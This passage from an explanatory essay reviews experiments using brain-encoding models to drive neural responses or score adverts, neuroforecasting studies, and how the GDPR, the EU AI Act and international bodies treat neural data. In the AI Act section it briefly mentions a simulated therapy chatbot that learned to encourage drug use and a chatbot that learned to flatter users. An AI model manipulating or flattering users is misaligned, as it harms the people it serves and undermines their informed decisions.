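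The experiment closest to chatbots used text. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They fitted a ridge regression to predict the average response of the brain's language areas from the internal activity of the language model GPT2-XL. On sentences left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38. Noise in the scans limited even a perfect model to about 0.56.

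The researchers then scored about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. They mixed these with the original sentences and showed them to new people.

| | Three people, sentences mixed | Four other people, sentences in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences chosen to raise activity | 85.7% above ordinary sentences | 12.9% above |
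| Sentences chosen to lower activity | 97.5% below | 56.6% below |

Activity changed in the same direction in both groups, which is good evidence that the model can be used to raise or lower activity in new people. The size of the effect is much less certain, because largely the same sentences raised activity by 86% in one design and 13% in the other, and seven people are too few to show what is typical.

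Tuckute and colleagues tested two more participants with random sentences they had edited to change the predicted response. Sentences edited to raise activity raised it by 57%, but those edited to lower it did not, probably because many of them resembled lists of words. The model had not been trained on word lists, so its predictions for them were unreliable.

### Videos and images that nobody has checked

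More recent work produces more elaborate stimuli, often without testing them on people. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves two-second videos to activate a chosen part of the visual cortex. The system represents each candidate as a list of attributes, such as the subject, lighting and camera movement. A generator turns 20 of these lists into pictures or videos, and an encoding model predicts the response to each. The system keeps the top 30%, mixes their attributes, changes some at random and repeats the process. It uses 400 evaluations to find a good still image and 200 more to find the best way to animate it.

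The results look like what a neuroscientist would expect. Videos evolved for a face area contained faces, and those for a motion area contained strong, coherent movement. In one demonstration, the search started from a picture of two stacked plasticine discs. When the target was a region involved in watching social interactions, the discs developed face-like features and began to move together.

Tang and colleagues did not show the videos to anyone in a scanner. They report that the predicted responses to these videos matched or exceeded those for the clips neuroscientists normally use to find these regions, but the same encoding model guided the search and scored the result. If the model overestimates responses to some kind of video, the search will favor that kind and the same error will inflate its score. Tang and colleagues say the videos may partly reflect the model's biases and that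 experiments with people are necessary.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) shows what such a bias could look like. Using a single consumer graphics card, Bladon and Bent adjusted images directly to raise TRIBE v2's predicted response for a face area. The highest-scoring image had a predicted response about four times that of a portrait photograph. It contained eyes, a nose and a mouth. When the search could use colour, it also added fine pink and teal texture that raised the prediction without making the picture more like a face.

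Small patterns that fool a neural network often mean nothing to a person. The fourfold figure may therefore mostly measure how much the search could change the model's predictions, and Bladon and Bent call the images adversarial. Gu and colleagues' results support this caution, since their generated images had no advantage over photographs in the face area of real brains.

### A stronger response is not persuasion

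Even when a stimulus changes brain activity as planned, the change may have nothing to do with influence. For example, Tuckute and colleagues chose the sentence "Turin loves me not, nor will." to excite the language areas and "We were sitting on the couch." to quieten them. The first is odd and takes some effort to read. The researchers found that surprise and grammatical form largely determined the strength of the response, so adverts written to maximise it would be confusing.

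Visual areas are no better as a target. Photographs of faces activate the face area, but people look at faces all day without changing their minds. To influence behaviour through a predicted brain response, a developer would need a region whose activity affects or at least tracks a decision, a model that predicts that region well, and stimuli that produce the predicted response in real people. The experiments on sentences and photographs meet the last two conditions for language and visual regions, but not the first.

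### Do predicted responses track replays on YouTube?

YouTube shows which parts of a popular video people replay most, which gives researchers a free measure of behaviour to compare with predicted brain activity. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) ran the public version of TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 videos, including music, comedy, talks and science. For each second, they reduced the model's 20,484 predictions to a single number by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The number is high when the model predicts large increases or decreases anywhere in the cortex.

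Viewers often replay the start of a video, and predicted brain activity often fades over time, so replays and predicted activity could be correlated for reasons unrelated to content. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed the smooth trend over time from both before comparing them. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and from the 0.04 they got using the soundtrack's loudness instead of predicted activity.

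They also checked five separate brain networks for a signal that the single number might have hidden. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. A frontal region linked to value gave 0.09, and the anterior insula, linked to emotional arousal, gave 0.04. None was reliably different from zero. TRIBE v2's predictions also had no clear relationship with each video's views or likes.

One check seemed to overturn the result. The researchers trained a further model to predict replays from the predicted brain activity. On videos it had not seen, it reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did a control that ignored the brain activity and used the average replay curve of the other videos. With a stricter correction for time, the trained model's output matched a video's own replay curve no better than it matched another video's. Anyone selling a tool with an accuracy figure like this should have to report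 the same control.

Predicted responses may still be useful despite the study's results. With 48 videos, Sahu and Pandey could not rule out correlations below about 0.1. Such a correlation would explain at most about 1% of the variation, but that might still be worth money to a platform choosing among millions of clips. All the videos were already popular, with at least 80,000 views, so the comparison with views and likes was a weak test. People also replay a moment for reasons other than enjoying it, such as missing what someone said.

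The public version of TRIBE v2 predicts activity only in the cortex, which is the most important limit. It leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity has the best record of forecasting what people choose.

### Forecasts from measured brain activity

That record comes from measured rather than predicted brain activity. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) describes an experiment in which 30 people decided, during fMRI scans, whether to fund real projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted each person's own decisions. Only accumbens activity also forecast which projects would succeed on the website weeks later.

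In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) reused the crowdfunding scans and a similar set for online videos. This time they tried to forecast the choices of 2,956 and 992 people on the internet. The table shows how much of the variation between projects or videos each forecast explained.

| Forecast based on | Crowdfunding | Videos |
|---|---|---|
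| Choices of the people in the scanner | 10% | 0.5% |
| Their brain activity in two regions | 25% | 22% |
| Both | 31% | 23% |

In both cases, the advantage of brain data came from activity in the accumbens. The researchers suggest that people share a quick emotional reaction but then add personal considerations, so a small group's first reactions represent other people better than its final choices do. Consistent with this, accumbens responses were more alike across participants than medial prefrontal responses were.

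These results are interesting but less solid than the number of internet users suggests, because their strength depends on the number of items forecast. The standard errors imply only about 36 projects and 32 videos. For the videos, the text also reports a t value of 4.09 for the accumbens, while the table's coefficient and standard error give about 2.8. When the internet sample closely resembled the people in the scanner, the scanned people's ordinary choices forecast crowdfunding about as well as their accumbens activity did. The internet samples' preferences correlated only weakly (0.12 and 0.24) with how the same projects and videos had done in the real world.

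*Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (Stallen, Borg and Knutson, 2021) reports a similar effect for share prices. In the first of two experiments, accumbens activity forecast whether a price would rise or fall, and activity in the anterior insula forecast when its direction would change. The insula result held in a second, preregistered experiment with new people and new stocks. The insula is part of the cortex, so TRIBE v2 covers it, but the insula activity that TRIBE v2 predicted did not track YouTube replays.

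The YouTube result and these forecasts are compatible. Genevsky and colleagues compared whole projects and videos, while Sahu and Pandey mainly compared moments within a video. The forecasts also used real reactions, which contain information that a model's average prediction may lose.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much could disappear. Suppose measured accumbens activity has a correlation of 0.5 with what a market does, and a model's prediction has a correlation of 0.2 with the measured activity, which would be optimistic for a deep region. If the prediction is related to the market only through the brain response, its correlation with the market is:

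0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Researchers would need about 780 videos to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. A test of a version of TRIBE v2 that includes the accumbens, using several hundred successful and unsuccessful videos, would be much better than any so far.

### Scoring adverts with an encoding model

Sahu and Pandey describe a growing practice of using brain-encoding models as ready-made predictors of engagement without waiting for that test. Building such a tool on TRIBE v2 is fairly easy. A user uploads a draft advert, the software runs the model, and a formula turns the predicted activity into a score or a curve showing where attention supposedly drops. The model predicts only brain activity, so the tool's maker has to invent the link to attention or sales.

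There seems to be no published evidence that these scores identify more effective adverts. Sahu and Pandey tested a whole-cortex signal, an obvious candidate for such a score, and it did no better than loudness. A convincing test would use the tool to choose between versions of an advert, show the chosen and rejected versions to randomly assigned viewers, and compare sales. The tool should also beat a marketer or an ordinary language model making the same choices.

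Meta released TRIBE v2's code and weights under a licence that forbids commercial use, so a company selling scores based on them would probably need Meta's permission. But a company could avoid the licence by training its own version, subject to the terms of the existing research datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues used. Their final training took less than a day on one older graphics processor, although preparing the inputs took another day on 128 of them.

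Large platforms have less reason to use predicted brain responses. A predicted response is calculated entirely from the video, so it contains no information about the audience beyond what the model learned from its 25 volunteers. A platform that wants more replays can train a model on billions of actual replays, using the same video as input. Sahu and Pandey even found a hint that converting video into predicted brain activity loses useful information. The visual features that go into TRIBE v2 contained a faint, statistically borderline signal about which moments people replayed, but the predicted brain activity did not.

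Encoding models would be more useful where behavioural data is scarce, such as for a new advert that nobody has seen. They could also be useful if they predicted something that clicks don't reveal, such as a fear or craving that people don't act on straight away. This would require an accurate model of deep brain regions and evidence that their predicted activity means the same thing outside the scanner.

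## Do neural-data rules cover trained models and predicted responses?

Few neural-data rules deal with models trained on labels that software decodes from brain recordings, such as "satisfied", and none clearly covers a predicted brain response for a person nobody has recorded. Nearly all the rules cover the recordings themselves, and many cover the decoded labels. Laws about what AI systems do to people can fill part of the gap for predicted responses, whatever data the systems learned from. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation.

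Suppose a company has an annotator in Dublin wear an EEG headset while she reads a chatbot's answers. The company keeps the recording and decodes how likely she is to be satisfied with each answer. It trains a reward model on thousands of these labels. It also uses an encoding model to predict how people in Lisbon, who have never worn a headset, would respond to an advert. The table shows how much of this each kind of binding law would cover if it applied to the company.

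| Kind of law | Recording | Decoded label | Trained model | Predicted response of an unrecorded person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Probably | Not mentioned | Probably not |
| US state laws on neural data | Usually, with exemptions | Depends on the state | Rarely | Generally not |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes | Yes, if someone can link it to a person | Only if it can reveal personal data | Only if the prediction is about a particular person |
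| EU AI Act | Only through the system that uses it | If it describes an emotion or intention | Some duties on developers | Only if it leads to harmful manipulation |

### Labels, models and predictions

A company can delete an EEG recording but keep a prediction made from it, such as a 72% chance that the person is satisfied with an answer. Whether that prediction still counts as neural data depends on the law. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, find it unclear whether each US state law covers inferences or only raw signals. Delaware's law, which takes effect in January, covers inferences that reveal sensitive information. Chile's constitution protects information that comes from brain activity, which seems to include such a prediction.

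Models are harder to cover because privacy laws apply to information about identifiable people, and a model's weights mix information from many people. A law usually covers a model only if someone could extract a person's data from it. California's general privacy law explicitly lists AI systems that can output personal information as a form that information can take. A chatbot trained on decoded preferences would almost never meet this test. A brain foundation model is a more plausible case because it is trained directly on recordings, though Hanley and colleagues treat it as an open question. They suggest that an attacker might enter the start of someone's EEG trace and have the model complete it.

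Hanley and colleagues also write that a practical limit on reusing brain recordings has weakened. Older methods needed labelled data, so seizure recordings were mostly used to train seizure detectors. Foundation models learn by predicting missing stretches of unlabelled recordings, so developers can combine data from hospitals, laboratories and headbands without deciding what the model is for.

Emotiv, the company Girardi took to court in Chile, has trained such a model on its own data and a public archive from Temple University Hospital. The archive includes seizure recordings from more than 14,000 patients. Hospital privacy rules stopped applying to the archive once the hospital removed identifying details and released it, and US state laws on neural data mostly exclude clinical archives. Hanley and colleagues propose that when developers combine datasets, the strictest consent terms should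 apply to the whole model for now. This is sensible, but outsiders could check whether developers followed this rule only if developers kept good records of where their data came from.

Regulators can also order companies to delete trained models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with customers' photos, after accusing it of misleading those customers. The order didn't depend on whether anyone could recover a photo from the models. A regulator could require the same of a headband maker, but it would first have to show that the company had broken the law when it collected or used the brain recordings.

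The prediction for Lisbon is different again, because nobody has measured anything about the audience. A model like Meta's TRIBE v2 gives the same prediction for every unrecorded person, so its output is information about the advert. Privacy law has little reason to protect an audience from such information, and a company could get something similar by showing the advert to a test audience. Any harm would come from what the company does with the prediction.

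### Should protection depend on the data or its use?

In October 2026, Solove argued that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. Many definitions of neural data cover only the central nervous system, though legislators could fix that by copying California's wider one. Solove's larger objection is that software can now learn a great deal about people's minds from data that doesn't come from the nervous system, so no definition would be wide enough. He wants lawmakers to rethink how they regulate personal data in general.

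The experiments on preference support him, because mouse movements and gaze also helped predict what people preferred. A company could train a reward model on either signal instead of EEG and get labels that mean much the same thing, but most US neural-data laws would apply only to the EEG.

In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), José Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center makes a related argument on behalf of researchers. He believes rules based on use would protect basic research and the people who provide the data "without freezing science". Definitions that vary between states make it harder for laboratories to collect and share recordings.

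Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, thinks how the Chilean court reached its decision should change how neuroscientists see the new laws. The ruling partly supports regulating data by its use, since the court objected to research that Girardi had not specifically approved, not to EEG recording itself. But the court also cited the constitution's special protection for brain activity, so it considered the source of the data relevant too.

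Some companies would also prefer rules that do not single out brain data. In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) argue for protecting people from inferences about their mental and health states, whatever technology is used. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, and such a rule would keep companies like his from being regulated more strictly than phone makers. That interest is a reason to read the argument carefully, though Solove, who has no implant business, makes a similar one.

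The best argument for making neural data a special category is that rules on use take effect only when someone uses the data. People have to decide long before then whether to let a headset record signals they cannot control. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario warns that neural data can reveal sexual orientation, cognitive performance and mental states without the person knowing. Neither the wearer nor the company can predict everything future software will find in a recording. Strict rules on collection can limit this risk before anyone knows what the data contains.

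Regulators can also inspect the collection of neural data more easily than its use. A regulator can see that a company sells headsets and ask for its consent forms. But the regulator would need a whistleblower or access to the company's servers to discover that it had run recordings from ten years ago through a new dementia detector.

Other arguments for a special category are weaker. Mass General Brigham's *Protecting brain data* says neural data is often more sensitive and harder to de-identify than other health information. That is true of some recordings, but the experts surveyed by Pernet and colleagues saw no obvious way to name a person from raw EEG. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for extra safeguards because of the brain's unique role in thought and personal identity. That role explains why people care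 about brain data, but today a diary or search history usually reveals far more about someone's thoughts than EEG does.

Special rules for neural data make sense for recordings, which can hold medical information nobody can yet read. Rules on use make more sense for labels and predictions, because data from a computer mouse or a video could produce the same ones. The Government of Spain similarly treats protecting neurodata and preventing its use to manipulate decisions as separate objectives. A company could meet the first by getting careful consent from 25 volunteers and still fail the second by using a model trained on their data to manipulate millions of people.

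A law based on use would also have to settle whether training counts as a use. Hanley and colleagues imagine researchers releasing a brain foundation model for medical purposes and a surveillance company then turning it into a tool for tracking employees' stress. If the law covers only the final use, nobody has to ask the patients before training on their data. If it covers training too, the researchers must somehow account for uses nobody has thought of yet.

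### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, including to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. In the EU, selling someone's data needs a legal basis, and the person has a right to know about it. UN News (2025) reported that makers of headbands, watches and similar products can sell the data they collect without restriction, which is wrong in the EU. Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata the new epicenter of data protection* more accurately observes that many requirements of existing data protection laws appear to apply to consumer neurotechnology.

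The GDPR does not name neural data, and how the data is classified affects whether a developer needs consent. Companies can sometimes process ordinary personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's. For special categories, such as health data and biometric data used for identification, they need explicit consent or another narrow exception. TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded project, asked lawmakers to clarify how neural data should be classified. Two years later, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy argued for a special classification, according to Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy* (2025).

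In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can fall into a special category if it reveals sensitive information indirectly. The case concerned officials' declarations of interests, but the same reasoning could cover a lot of EEG data, since neurologists can look for signs of epilepsy in it, so a cautious developer would ask for explicit consent.

The annotator's decoded labels are personal data too, as long as the company can link them to her. She can ask to see them. If the company relied on her consent, she can also withdraw it and usually have the labels deleted.

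For trained models, the most useful guidance is a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. A chatbot trained on decoded preferences would probably meet that test. But regulators can still act against unlawful training, and the board lists deleting the model as a possible measure. The opinion guides regulators but is not itself a law.

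An average prediction for everyone in Lisbon is not personal data. If the company fine-tuned the encoding model on one customer's scans, or predicted a named customer's reaction from their browsing history, the prediction would be about that person, so the GDPR would apply even if the prediction was wrong. That customer could object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company would have to stop using it that way. Someone who only saw the highest-scoring advert would have no such right, because the company used none of their data to score it.

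### The AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models, including a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people when an emotion-recognition system is operating on them | 2 August 2026 |
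| Safety and documentation duties for emotion-recognition systems that remain legal | 2 December 2027 |

The last group of duties was originally due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it.

The ban on emotion inference could stop companies from putting EEG headsets on annotators in the EU. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, list satisfaction and surprise as examples of emotions and exclude physical states such as fatigue. A decoder that labels an employee "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" therefore looks like emotion recognition. The ban has no exception for employees who agree, so the Dublin annotator's employer may be breaking the law even if she consents.

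A company could reply that the Act exempts research and development on AI systems before they reach the market. That defence is stronger for the unfinished chatbot than for the decoder, which the company is already using on its staff. A decoder of error-related potentials (ErrPs) would be easier to defend, because noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion. The rules on emotion recognition do not cover the Lisbon prediction, because they apply only to systems that use biometric data from the person concerned.

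The remaining ban, on manipulation, applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The recitals mention that machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier.

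A real version of the simulated therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use would probably meet the harm condition. The ban could apply even if nobody had designed the chatbot to manipulate anyone, because it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. Under the recitals, an intention to cause harm is unnecessary. A chatbot that had learned to compliment its users in every answer would probably fall outside the ban, because each compliment does little harm.

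The advert in Lisbon would be difficult to challenge. According to the recitals, common and lawful advertising practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves. A regulator would also have to show that the advert had impaired viewers' decisions, and researchers have not yet shown that choosing material by its predicted brain response changes anyone's decisions.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It doesn't mention temporary anxiety or tiredness, the vulnerabilities a headset would be best able to detect.

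Hanley and colleagues object that the AI Act focuses on deployment, not training. They are mostly right about brain data. Developers of general-purpose models have to summarise their training content, and developers of high-risk systems will have to check the quality of their training data, but neither duty gives a say to the people whose brain activity was recorded. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, a study of the Act's banned and high-risk categories, suggests that its findings could support the view that new neurorights are unnecessary. That view is reasonable for emotion inference at work, which the Act already restricts more firmly than Chile's amendment does. It is less convincing for a company that only stores recordings, because the Act regulates AI systems, not data storage.

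### International recommendations

Several international bodies have published advice on neural data since late 2025. None of it binds companies or governments, though it may influence new laws.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Stanford Law School's *Who owns digital thoughts?* (2026), the recommendation urges governments to prevent harmful uses, including manipulation, but contains no enforceable prohibitions. It also stresses informed consent for collecting and using neural data, and warns that unequal power at work or in commerce can make consent less meaningful. Both points apply to companies that train AI on their annotators' or customers' brain data.

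The recommendation also partly answers Solove's objection. According to EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026), it uses the term "indirect neural data" for information from eye tracking, heart-rate monitors and analysis of facial expressions. A government that followed the recommendation could protect the gaze data used in reward models as well as EEG data. But eye trackers and heart-rate monitors measure the person, so the term does not obviously cover a response predicted from a video.

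The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on neurodata governance in October 2026. In LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, OECD analysts described a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies generally treat "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions, as separate from the physiological signal. Many US laws leave this distinction unclear.

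The OECD's analysts advise against a single rule for all neurotechnology and want governments to clarify who is responsible as data moves between companies. They warn that AI systems that keep adapting face legal uncertainty. Most of the companies wanted clearer guidance on how medical-device, AI and privacy rules fit together. The analysts' advice mainly concerns managing data and would do more to control training than to prevent manipulation.

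The study also suggests that privacy laws may have had little practical effect so far. The companies reported dealing with medical-device regulators, but almost none had dealt with a data protection authority, as Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation pointed out. The UK's data protection regulator hopes to consult on guidance for neurodata in early 2027.

In October 2026, a senior UN human rights official presented the General Assembly with an August report by Secretary-General António Guterres that deals with police, courts and prisons. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) gives the example of a test that Indian police have used since the 2000s. A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software checks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. In 2010, India's Supreme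 Court ruled that forcing suspects to take a related brain test violated their right not to incriminate themselves.

Guterres wants governments to ban compulsory brain tests in justice systems, including any that claim to read thoughts or intentions. He also recommends banning the use of neurotechnology for social control. Of his proposals, this is the most relevant to manipulation, but none of them would stop a chatbot from flattering its users.

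He goes further on data, advising governments to give neural data the highest level of legal protection and to set clear limits on its sale, reuse and sharing. A limit on reuse could require a company to get new permission before training a model on old recordings. Global Issues reports that the document defines neural data as data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system. That definition would clearly cover recordings, but a government adopting it would still have to decide whether it covers labels decoded from them.

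The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has been drafting guidelines on neural data under its data protection treaty. A 2025 draft set aside sections for limits on mental inferences and on uses in marketing. Such limits could restrict what companies do with brain data even when people have consented.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, comes closest to covering all four items in the table. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow. The group is concerned with the whole chain of devices, models and companies that collect and reuse neural data. It warns that such systems could infer hidden mental states, personalise their influence and shape people's thinking through continuous feedback. It also acknowledges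 that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed, and says that regulation should be proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) reports that an expert group recommends stronger EU protection for neural data and for inferences derived from it. The group also calls for responsible development of brain foundation models and a review of whether existing EU rules are adequate.

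This would protect the audience in Lisbon only if "derived inference" covers predictions about people other than those who provided the neural data, since the encoding model was trained on data from volunteers. Otherwise, the audience would still have to rely on the ban on manipulation.
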